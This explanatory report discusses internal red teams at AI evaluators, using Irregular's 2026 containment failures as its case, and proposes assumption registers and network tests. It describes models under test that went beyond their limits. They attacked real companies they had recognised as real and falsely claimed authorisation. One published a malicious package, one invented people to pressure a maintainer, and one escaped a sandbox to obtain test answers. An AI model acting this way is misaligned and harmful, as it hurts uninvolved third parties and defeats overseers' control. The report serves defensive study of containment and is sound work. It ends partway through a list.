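# Internal red teams that test an AI security evaluator's own assumptions about containment and model control

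## What an internal red team at an AI evaluator does

An internal red team is a group of employees assigned to find where their own organisation's beliefs and defences are wrong. On 14 August 2026 Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for hacking ability, announced what amounts to one, after models under test in its simulated networks had reached the public internet and attacked real organisations. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's account of what went wrong, promised a "dedicated internal team to challenge our own assumptions about security, containment, and model control".

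Irregular is an evaluator, meaning a firm or institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Its new internal red team tests Irregular's own simulated networks, settings and monitoring, and the beliefs of the people who run them. The announcement is easy to misread because evaluators also use "red teaming" to mean testing models, and customers pay Irregular to find out what a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can do. The new team may use a model as a tool, but its job is not to grade the model.

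### What Irregular has made public

Irregular promised the team in part of one sentence, listing it among its immediate measures alongside more manual review of what models do during tests and more layers of detection. It did not say how many people the team would have, who would lead it, whom it would report to, whether it could halt an evaluation or delay a delivery, how often it would test, or whether anyone outside the company would see the results. The company wrote that it was "establishing" the team, so it is unclear whether anyone was working on it yet. Irregular did not call the group a "red team", but the task it described is what red teams do.

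Omer Nevo, the firm's chief technology officer, put its staff at 50 in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Each full-time red team member is 2 per cent of a workforce that size, so a team of more than a handful would be surprising, and its members will personally know the engineers whose work they criticise.

Irregular's later public statements have mostly been about other subjects. Nevo told Globes that clients want Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed. In August the chief executive, Dan Lahav, published *The End-State Fallacy*, an essay about a period in which AI strengthens attackers faster than defenders. He spoke at a conference in London on 3 November, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that he blamed human error and time pressure for the incidents and called the fix "actually very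 straightforward". The article does not mention an internal team.

Lahav's account is hard to square with the August promise. If one misapplied setting was the whole problem, a checklist would fix it and nobody would need a standing group of sceptics. Irregular's own post contains a better argument for the group. The company thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but doubts this will stay true as models get stronger. A checklist also catches a wrong setting only if someone doubts the setting enough to look, and Irregular believed its setting was right until a customer found otherwise. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Anthropic discovered the problem and then told Irregular.

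Irregular also promised an open white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, with standards for internet access as a main subject, but gave no date. No published version had been found by 4 December 2026, though it may have been released without press notice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own and named three changes it would make before resuming them. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. Irregular's promise is less detailed, and Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports early complaints from security researchers that the August post was vague.

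### How a cyber evaluation works

Lahav and Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. It sells assessments to companies that build AI models, measuring how far a model could get as a hacker and advising on the safeguards needed before its public release. Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models* reports that Irregular also builds test infrastructure for governments, including Britain's.

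A job starts with a scenario. In the one Irregular highlights in its post, a malicious employee at a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from a production database, and the model has to help. Irregular's threat analysts and its partners had both identified this as a realistic danger. The model had to scout the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn how the network was laid out, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

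Engineers then build the evaluation environment, the simulated network, tools and accounts used in the test. They invent a company and check that nobody already uses its name. They write instructions that give the model the target's name and internal addresses. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, engineers usually tell the model that it is in a safe testing environment and should do whatever the goal requires.

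An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one scenario, from first instruction to stop. It can last hundreds of turns, and in each turn the model acts and sees the result. Irregular carries out thousands of runs or more before a release. They cover the new model, a baseline model for comparison and often several more, and the engineers vary the parameters to represent different threats. In some runs the task is impossible, and the evaluator scores the techniques the model tries. In others, it scores how effectively the model breaks in. The developer receives the results with recommended safeguards.

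Irregular says its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. The Indian Express reports tests lasting days or weeks, and Calcalist's sources describe tests that run for up to 72 hours, so the figures may not all measure the same thing. If Irregular's figure is right for most jobs, those jobs are too short for a week-long check. An internal red team would have to do much of its work between jobs, on environments the firm expects to reuse.

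Incidents are rare relative to the number of runs, which also helps explain how an evaluator can hold a false belief about its containment for a long time. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and a job had 5,000 independent runs. The chance of finishing the job with no incidents would be 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. A clean record on past jobs is therefore weak evidence that containment works, and someone has to look for gaps deliberately.

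### Containment and model control

Irregular promised to question its assumptions about containment and model control, but its post doesn't define either term. In this report, containment means the technical limits that keep a model's actions inside the evaluation environment. Model control is broader and means keeping a model's actions within what the test permits, through limits, monitoring and shutdown.

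Containment and control can fail independently. If someone leaves open a route to the internet and no model takes it, containment has failed but control has not. If a model stays on the simulated network but tampers with the logs its supervisors rely on, control has failed even though containment has held. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology makes this distinction in the title of her essay, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026). She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do, which would make control failures harder to find than containment failures.

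A test environment can be contained while still connected to the internet. Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet, and Bloomberg attributes a similar view to the AI Security Institute. Such an environment is contained if traffic goes only where the operator has allowed it to go, which is considerably harder to verify than physical disconnection.

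*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (October 2026) contains the nearest thing to an official definition of lost control. It is voluntary guidance from three American agencies: NIST, the federal standards institute; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean the most capable AI systems. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody directed it to take and thereby breaks explicit or implicit limits that the operator placed on the task or set up to ensure human oversight. If an attacker tricked the agent into an action, the agencies count it as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the guidance also covers near-misses,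 which are events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The open route that no model took would probably count as a near-miss.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the fictional name in a test matches a real domain or organisation, which is called a name collision, and the model attacks the real one. Irregular says the operator did not direct the attack in its own case, and points out that the instructions gave addresses inside the simulated network. A sceptic could reply that the instructions also gave the name, and the model went after the name. The word "implicit" probably rules out the sceptic's reading, since no evaluator means to permit attacks on strangers. A large part of an internal red team's job is to get the evaluator to write down in advance exactly what its test permits, so that it doesn't need to argue about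 it afterwards.

### How a red team differs from other checks

Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, acknowledges in IEEE Spectrum that the concept is not always well defined, and he advises people who red-team AI to "challenge assumptions". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. It describes red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should examine an organisation's governance and the assumptions behind a design, as well as hardware, software and models.

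A red team differs most clearly from a penetration test, an audit or an incident review in what it assumes. The example here is an evaluator's belief that its fictional company name belongs to nobody.

A penetration tester is hired to attack a buyer's systems. The two agree in advance on the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials and the conditions for stopping. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, observes that these terms assume the environment behaves as both parties think it does. The tester would attack the fictional company's servers without questioning the company's name.

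An auditor takes a written standard as given and checks whether the firm followed it, for example whether the engineers checked the name and kept a record. Irregular says an initial review took place but missed the real domain because few people knew of it, and an audit might well have passed that review.

An incident review starts from harm that has already happened and works backwards, so it would find the collision only after the attack. The American agencies advise operators to also use the review to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

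A red team questions the evaluator's beliefs before anything has gone wrong. If the evaluator believes that a domain name used in a test isn't real, the red team asks whether it might be, or whether somebody could register it later. It also asks whether anything else in the setup would stop the traffic if the model attacked that domain. Irregular now says that it needs to review names continuously because new domains keep appearing, something a red team could have pointed out before the first run.

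An internal red team examines the whole testing harness and the decisions that shaped it. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published on 12 November 2026, uses the term "testing harness" for the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that surround a model under test. It cautions evaluators against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk.

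Few people are trained in both the AI and the cybersecurity sides of this work. According to a review cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), AI red teams and cyber red teams work mostly apart, with their own researchers and conferences. An evaluator's internal team needs to know both how networks leak and what a model tends to do when it is stuck on a task and looking for another way to complete it. Calcalist highlights that both of Irregular's founders were world debating champions and used to challenging assumptions. That background may have helped produce the idea of the team, but the team also needs time and authority to do its work.

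### The working cycle

Irregular has not described how its team will work, but the official guidance is detailed enough to sketch a cycle. The team begins with an assumption register, a written list of what must be true for a test to be safe, with the check that would show each item false. One entry might read "no machine in this environment can reach the public internet". The team then tries to prove the entries wrong under rules of engagement, the written limits on what it may touch, who may stop it and whom it must tell. To check the entry on internet access, it could send a harmless request from inside the environment to a server that the evaluator owns. The American agencies recommend that both humans and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes their condition that AI systems take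 part only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed. The agencies also recommend testing the monitors this way, and the Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown too. The team reports what it finds to someone who can delay an evaluation; under the American guidance, runs start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Engineers fix the fault, and the team repeats the check that failed. It also rechecks entries that passed, because scenarios, domains and models all change. Irregular has acknowledged that evaluations need to be revalidated before each run, though it has not said whether the new team will do this.

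## The 2026 testing incidents and the assumptions they broke

If Irregular had kept an assumption register in the first half of 2026, at least five entries would have been false: the target company is fictional, the network is closed, the evaluator and the developer have the same understanding of the set-up, a model will stop when it meets a real system, and somebody will notice if it doesn't. While these assumptions went unchecked, models from four developers broke into real organisations. That summer, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI each had an incident with a different cause, and a team looking only for Irregular's mistake would have missed both.

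### The company that turned out to exist

The case Irregular describes in most detail comes from its insider-threat scenario about a malicious employee. When the engineers first checked the invented company name, they missed a real domain that matched it. This made no difference in the vast majority of runs, because the model kept to the internal addresses in its instructions.

The environment had internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, often hundreds of turns in, models found the real company's website and attacked it as though it were part of the test. Irregular says they exploited vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and got into a production database. One model went to another site with a somewhat similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted there publicly. The real domain lacked several common security practices, and Irregular thinks most leading models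 could have broken into it easily, so it does not consider any one model's success significant.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. That is about 1 in 23,500, comparable to Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. But Anthropic's total covers many evaluations besides the faulty ones, and four of the six runs were repeats of a single evaluation. Neither company has said how many times Anthropic ran that evaluation. If it ran 400 times, its failure rate would be 1 in 100, so a low overall rate can hide a scenario that fails fairly often.

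In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. He said that Irregular had not configured its "isolation guards" as planned for these tests, and that the models had not subverted any safeguard. He also said Irregular solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened", which presumably means the day it learned of the problem, because the earliest known incident dates from January and Irregular heard from Anthropic in late July. Bloomberg notes that he has disclosed few technical details. Given how fast Irregular works, time pressure could plausibly explain getting a setting wrong once, but it explains less well why nobody caught the error for about six months.

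### What the developers disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It told Irregular on 27 July and went public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

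Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the colliding name in four separate runs, extracting credentials and reaching a database that held several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in a longer assessment in September that, in the most aggressive run, the model also downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software while trying to reach its simulated target. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

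An internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the environment shut down each target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's systems. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened the previous January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's software stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's July search had missed these transcripts, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched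 about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its total is four incidents in seven runs.

OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular. OpenAI's prompt had also told the model it had no internet access, and the fictional target's name also matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI stressed that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape or a previously unknown software flaw. It did not say when the test ran or how many runs went wrong.

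Meta confirmed a case within days. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (Willison, 2026). Mann, citing unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed another company's internal systems. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), the test took place in early July, the model altered a website's database, and Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

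Google's incident was the last to become public, in September. EconoTimes cites a Wall Street Journal report in which Google confirmed that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May. The public accounts do not name the three companies.

### Two incidents with other causes

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents in 10 of those runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into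 approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says several cases came close.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The gap suggests a difference between the models, but AISI describes most of the 19 actions as one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

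AISI wrongly assumed that agents would use the internet only for the purposes it intended. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use open internet access. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with safety training. It had also judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Faulty prompts in some runs led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed them to go beyond the limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

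The AISI runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Something similar may have happened in Irregular's tests, where Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the real company's site that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. An evaluator that treats runs as independent when estimating its risk will underestimate the chance of several going wrong together.

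OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is the hardest of the three for an evaluator to guard against. OpenAI ran the test in what it calls a "highly isolated environment". The only network access allowed was for installing software packages, and it passed through a third-party program that OpenAI hosted internally. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through OpenAI's research systems to Hugging Face's, where they obtained the test's solutions. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, calls this a genuine escape from a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software) and contrasts it with Irregular's misconfiguration.

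A red team would have had to question a different assumption in each case. At Irregular, anyone who tested the network for an open route would have found one. At AISI, the same test would have confirmed that the network was working as intended, so the red team would have needed to question the decision to allow internet access. At OpenAI, an engineer comparing the settings with the design would probably have found nothing wrong, and the red team would have needed to ask what would happen if the isolating software itself failed.

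### The name is fictional

In its August post, Irregular attributes the name collision to human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the constant creation of new domains. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different explanations: a process failure, an unavoidable limitation, and an accident of timing. He argues that only one can be the actual cause, and Irregular doesn't say which.

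Irregular's wording nearly rules out timing as an explanation, since its initial review could only have missed a domain that already existed. Woodward is probably too strict about the other two explanations, because an obscure domain and a careless check can together cause one failure. Obscurity is still a weak excuse, because anyone can look up whether a domain is registered.

Anthropic wrote in July that the fictional company "shared a name" with an active domain, but in September it wrote that the real company had a "nearly identical" name. If the later wording is accurate, a search for the exact name might have found nothing, and the engineers would have needed to look for near matches as well. The model that strayed to a second, similarly named site also suggests a need to check near matches. Woodward says Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names directly addresses only domains that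 become relevant later. That is a fair criticism, because repeating the original check would probably miss the same domain again.

### The network is closed

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrongly told their models that there was no internet access. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, and that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal it.

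A quick check could still have given the wrong answer. In the internal research model's exercise, the model reached the internet through an open connection on the target machines. An engineer who tried to load a website from the model's starting machine might have failed and wrongly concluded that the model was contained. The assumption to test is that no machine the model could reach or take over has a route to the internet, and testing that takes much more work.

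The prompt's false assurance of isolation also made the failure worse. It gave the models a reason to treat everything they reached as simulated, and much of their written reasoning followed that logic. A model with no information about its network might have treated an unfamiliar website as real. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if it had been told it had internet access.

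### Both parties understand the set-up alike

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and Lahav used the same word in November. Neither has explained what each side thought the other had agreed to. A mismatch was easy because Irregular built the environment, while the statement that there was no internet access was in Anthropic's prompt. Irregular also believes that some tests need internet access. A firm that allows it for some jobs and forbids it for others has to get the setting right every time, and its customer has to know which setting applies to its job.

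Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. That would help with misunderstandings between companies, but the models also had an incomplete description, since none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. In July Anthropic suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

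Later experiments give some reason to doubt that stating the scope once at the start of a task is enough. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder. The runs in these incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given only at the start could be far back in the transcript by the time it is needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers interrupted a model that was already misbehaving, and a clear limit at the start might have prevented the misbehaviour.

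### A model will stop when it meets a real system

In July Anthropic described three models and found it somewhat reassuring that the newest, an internal research model, stopped unprompted once it recognised a real company. In September Anthropic reported that researchers had replayed the transcript from that point, letting the model take up to ten more actions, and that it backed off in 5.5 per cent of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its original decision to stop now looks partly like luck.

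Mythos 5 did worse. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but made little use of it once it had committed to a plan. When researchers added stronger evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of replays that acknowledged a possibly real target rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead stayed at roughly 45 per cent. The model abandoned its original route only when researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet.

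Opus 4.7 often continued its attack even though it recognised the target as real. When asked during the attack, it called the company real in 89 per cent of its answers and claimed to have authorisation in 75 per cent. Evidence that the business was genuine did not change its behaviour, but explicit prohibitions did. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model will stop once it recognises that a system is real.

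Tests that gave the model no way out were partly to blame. Two of the four models had lost their targets and could not finish the task. The January model tried eight times to quit and couldn't. When researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to end the exercise, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. A working exit seems an easy precaution, but later on, once the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays.

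Anthropic no longer stands by its July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs, and it now describes the conduct as biased reasoning and recklessness. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, Woodward and Rogoyski find the new account more candid than most but object to language that implies intent, such as calling a model "willing" to do harm. The replay figures count what the models did, so they don't depend on resolving that dispute. Their reliability does depend on how closely an edited transcript reproduces the original situation, and Anthropic admits the reproduction is imperfect.

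Newer models do better, but the assumption is still not safe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Somebody would notice

As far as the published accounts show, Irregular, its customers and the people whose systems the models entered all noticed nothing for months, though each was in a position to. Before publishing its July disclosure, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it covered, and neither had detected the activity. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert within about three days, but AISI had nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Irregular's defence is that logs from a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so an attack on the wrong target doesn't stand out. That is a fair description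 of the difficulty, but it is also a reason not to have relied on monitoring as a backstop while the other four assumptions went untested.

### One issue or many incidents

Irregular says the cases at its customers are all one issue. On 7 August a spokesperson told Martin that the three cases then known were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients were affected. A week later the company wrote that everything came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", without giving a total. Woodward replied in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

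The evidence suggests that Irregular's testing environments caused the incidents. OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers from the same testing environment. Anthropic traces all four of its cases to environments that Irregular built, and believes that none would have happened if those environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* likewise treats the four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than independent model failures.

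The claim about a single scenario is much harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and described the fourth as a different challenge in the same environment. Only one of the four began with the colliding name. If Irregular had caught the name but left the network open, the other three could still have happened. Irregular may be using "scenario" to mean the whole environment, in which case its statement is roughly right but badly worded.

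The disclosures give these details for the tests that involved Irregular:

| Developer and model | Test date (2026) | Made public | Reported effect on outsiders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | One third party, in one run | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | 30 July | One company, in four runs | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | 30 July | Package ran on 15 systems; one security company's database entered | Anthropic |
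| Anthropic, internal research model | April to July | 30 July | One company, in one run | Anthropic |
| Google, Gemini | May | September | Three companies | EconoTimes |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Early August | One company | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | 4 August | One website | OpenAI |

The table adds up to nine organisations, counting one for each of Anthropic's incidents and leaving out the other systems that ran the package. The true number may well be lower, because Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the same domain. If every organisation reached by a Google, Meta or OpenAI model was also on Anthropic's list, the total would be four. Irregular is best placed to give the exact number but has not done so.

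Woodward is right about the count, but he goes too far in saying that Irregular contradicts itself when it insists on a single issue and shortly afterwards calls internet access a factor in "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". Both claims can be true if the many incidents include those at AISI and OpenAI. He has a stronger objection to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or a leak of any customer's data. The customers are the AI developers, and the organisations that lost credentials and records were not customers of anybody involved.

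On 14 August, Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed anything by then. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular said it told the developers, including Google, in late July. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or the August statement was wrong. For another month, anyone relying on that post would have thought that three developers were involved when there were four.

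## Turning assumptions about containment into safe tests

Irregular has promised its customers a record of set-ups and assumptions, which would give it most of what it needs for an assumption register. Intelligence analysts and military planners have kept similar lists for decades, and an evaluator can use much of their method.

### Two older methods

American intelligence analysts test their premises with a key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes. Analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise behind it, stated or unstated. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions. They then drop the premises the conclusion doesn't need and note what information would undermine the rest. The manual's example is the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators largely assumed they were looking for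 a white man in a white van, but the killers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. The assumption also affected what people noticed, since witnesses kept reporting white vans.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out assumption-based planning for the US Army in 1993. They call an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. For an assumption that is both, the planner prepares a signpost (an event that would warn of trouble), a shaping action (a step that helps keep the assumption true) and a hedging action (a step that limits the damage if it fails anyway). For example, an evaluator might believe that its target's name is fictional. A stranger registering a similar domain would be a signpost, buying the matching domain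 would be a shaping action, and blocking outbound traffic would be a hedging action.

Analysts and planners often have to wait for events to prove their assumptions wrong. An evaluator runs the network its assumptions are about, so it can test them before the next job. The register therefore needs a record of each assumption's last test, which neither older method emphasises.

### What goes in each entry

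A useful claim is a single sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "No machine in this environment can contact anything outside it except the developer's model service." "The environment is secure" is too vague for any one observation to refute. The prompt is a good source of claims because every factual statement in it is something the evaluator or the developer believes about the set-up. Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models that they had no internet access, and a proper test of that statement would have exposed the open connection.

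The second field is the evidence. An engineer's memory of choosing a setting is weak evidence, and a design document is not much stronger. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that could help grade the evidence, taken from a public taxonomy of agent sandboxes that is still under community review. A limit scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the program inside can ignore it. It scores 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings, 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is structural.

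An instruction in a prompt would score 1 on this scale. Irregular's "isolation guards", which its staff failed to configure as planned, would probably have scored 2. But the score describes only a limit's design, and even a well-designed limit has no effect unless it is switched on. OpenAI's package-installation program might also have scored reasonably well until a model found the flaw in it. The score is worth recording alongside a test result, but it can't replace one.

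Each entry also needs a named owner who is responsible for keeping the claim true. The red team should not own the entries it tests, because it would then be assessing its own work. When two companies share a set-up, each entry needs an owner from both. Irregular built the environments and Anthropic's prompt described them, so the claim about internet access needed an owner at each company.

Before running a test, the team writes down what result would show the claim is false. Otherwise a worrying result is easy to explain away, especially in an environment full of deliberate attacks.

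The record of the last test should contain more than a date and a tick. SC Media's commentary on testing contracts borrows a standard from software operations. When something goes wrong six months after a change, the operator should be able to find which version ran, what settings applied, who approved them and what had changed. The delay in the Irregular case was almost exactly that long, from January to July. A customer with such records could check whether its own runs had used the faulty configuration, but Anthropic had to look for traces. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its wider search first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic deliberately made this search broad, so good records would have shortened it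 without making it unnecessary.

The last field lists what else depends on the claim. Anthropic's July review, which missed the January incident, shows why this matters. The review covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and it relied on an AI agent to search for them. A mistaken belief about which runs could reach the internet can therefore distort the investigation as well as the test.

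Here is how the two beliefs that failed most visibly at Irregular might look as entries:

| Field | "The company name is fictional" | "The environment is closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No outside organisation uses this name or a near match, and no outsider holds a matching domain | No machine the model can reach or take over can contact anything outside, except the developer's model service |
| Evidence | Dated searches of domain and company registers | Network settings and the result of a connection test |
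| Owner | The engineer who wrote the scenario | The engineer who runs the network, and a counterpart at the developer |
| What would show it false | A registration by anyone but the evaluator | One request arriving at an outside server that the evaluator owns |
| Last test | Immediately before each run | After the last change of settings and before the model starts |
| What depends on it | Any instruction that gives the name as a target | The prompt's statements about the internet, and the harmlessness of a name collision |

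A register is no use for assumptions that nobody thinks to write down. AISI would have had trouble listing "agents will use the internet only for the purposes we intend", because it had not thought this needed stating. Outsiders and new staff may spot unstated assumptions more easily than the engineers who built the test. A premortem, in which a group imagines that a plan has failed and explains why, can also uncover them.

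The register may also grow faster than a small team can test it. Anthropic had a comparable problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was creating them faster than it could properly review them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and its review flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and configuration errors. Many of those faults had nothing to do with containment, so the figure can't be used to estimate Irregular's error rate. It does suggest that a firm with a 48-hour turnaround should expect some errors in its library of reusable environments, and should first test the entries that containment depends on most.

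### Checking the company name

Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run will help more if the search also covers near matches. A ten-letter name has more than 500 variants that differ by one added, missing or changed letter, and each could exist under .com, .net, .io and hundreds of other endings. These are too many to check by hand, but a program can check them before every run. The program should also search company registers, because a business can trade under a name without owning the matching domain.

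Any plausible name will be similar to some names that already belong to somebody, so the evaluator can't insist on one with no matches. Somebody has to decide which matches are close enough to reject the name, and the evaluator can block the rest at the edge of the network. Blocking is only a partial safeguard, because it doesn't cover similar names that the program didn't generate.

Removing the assumption is usually better. In 1999, the internet standards document RFC 2606 reserved the domain endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. Registrars can't sell a name that ends in .test, so no stranger can own one. Inside the simulated network, the evaluator's own name server can direct such a name to a practice machine. If a request for the name leaks onto the public internet, name servers should reply by default that it doesn't exist, under RFC 6761 from 2013.

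RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, example.net and example.org, but these are a poor choice for a hacking test because they lead to real web servers. The body that administers internet names runs those servers for use in documentation, and a model that escaped the test environment could attack them.

Reserved domains have two drawbacks. A company whose website ends in .test is obviously fake, and a model that notices may behave differently than it would if it believed the target was real. A reserved domain also doesn't stop a model from searching the web for the company's name and finding a real business that shares it. An evaluator that needs a convincing address can buy a domain and keep it registered, so that a leaked attack reaches the evaluator's own server. The domain's expiry date then belongs in the register, because a stranger could buy the domain if it lapses.

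Both remedies are cheap, but most of Anthropic's incidents did not involve the name, so the other entry in the table matters more.

### Checking that the environment is closed

The basic test is a harmless script that runs inside the environment and tries to contact a server the evaluator owns. The script must fail before anyone starts a model. A careful version has five steps:

1. The team sets up the outside server and confirms from an ordinary office connection that the script can reach it.
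2. An engineer freezes the environment's settings.
3. The team runs the script on every machine that the model will start on, attack or possibly take over. The script tries each kind of traffic those machines can send, including requests to look up a name.
4. The team reads the server's log as well as the script's own output.
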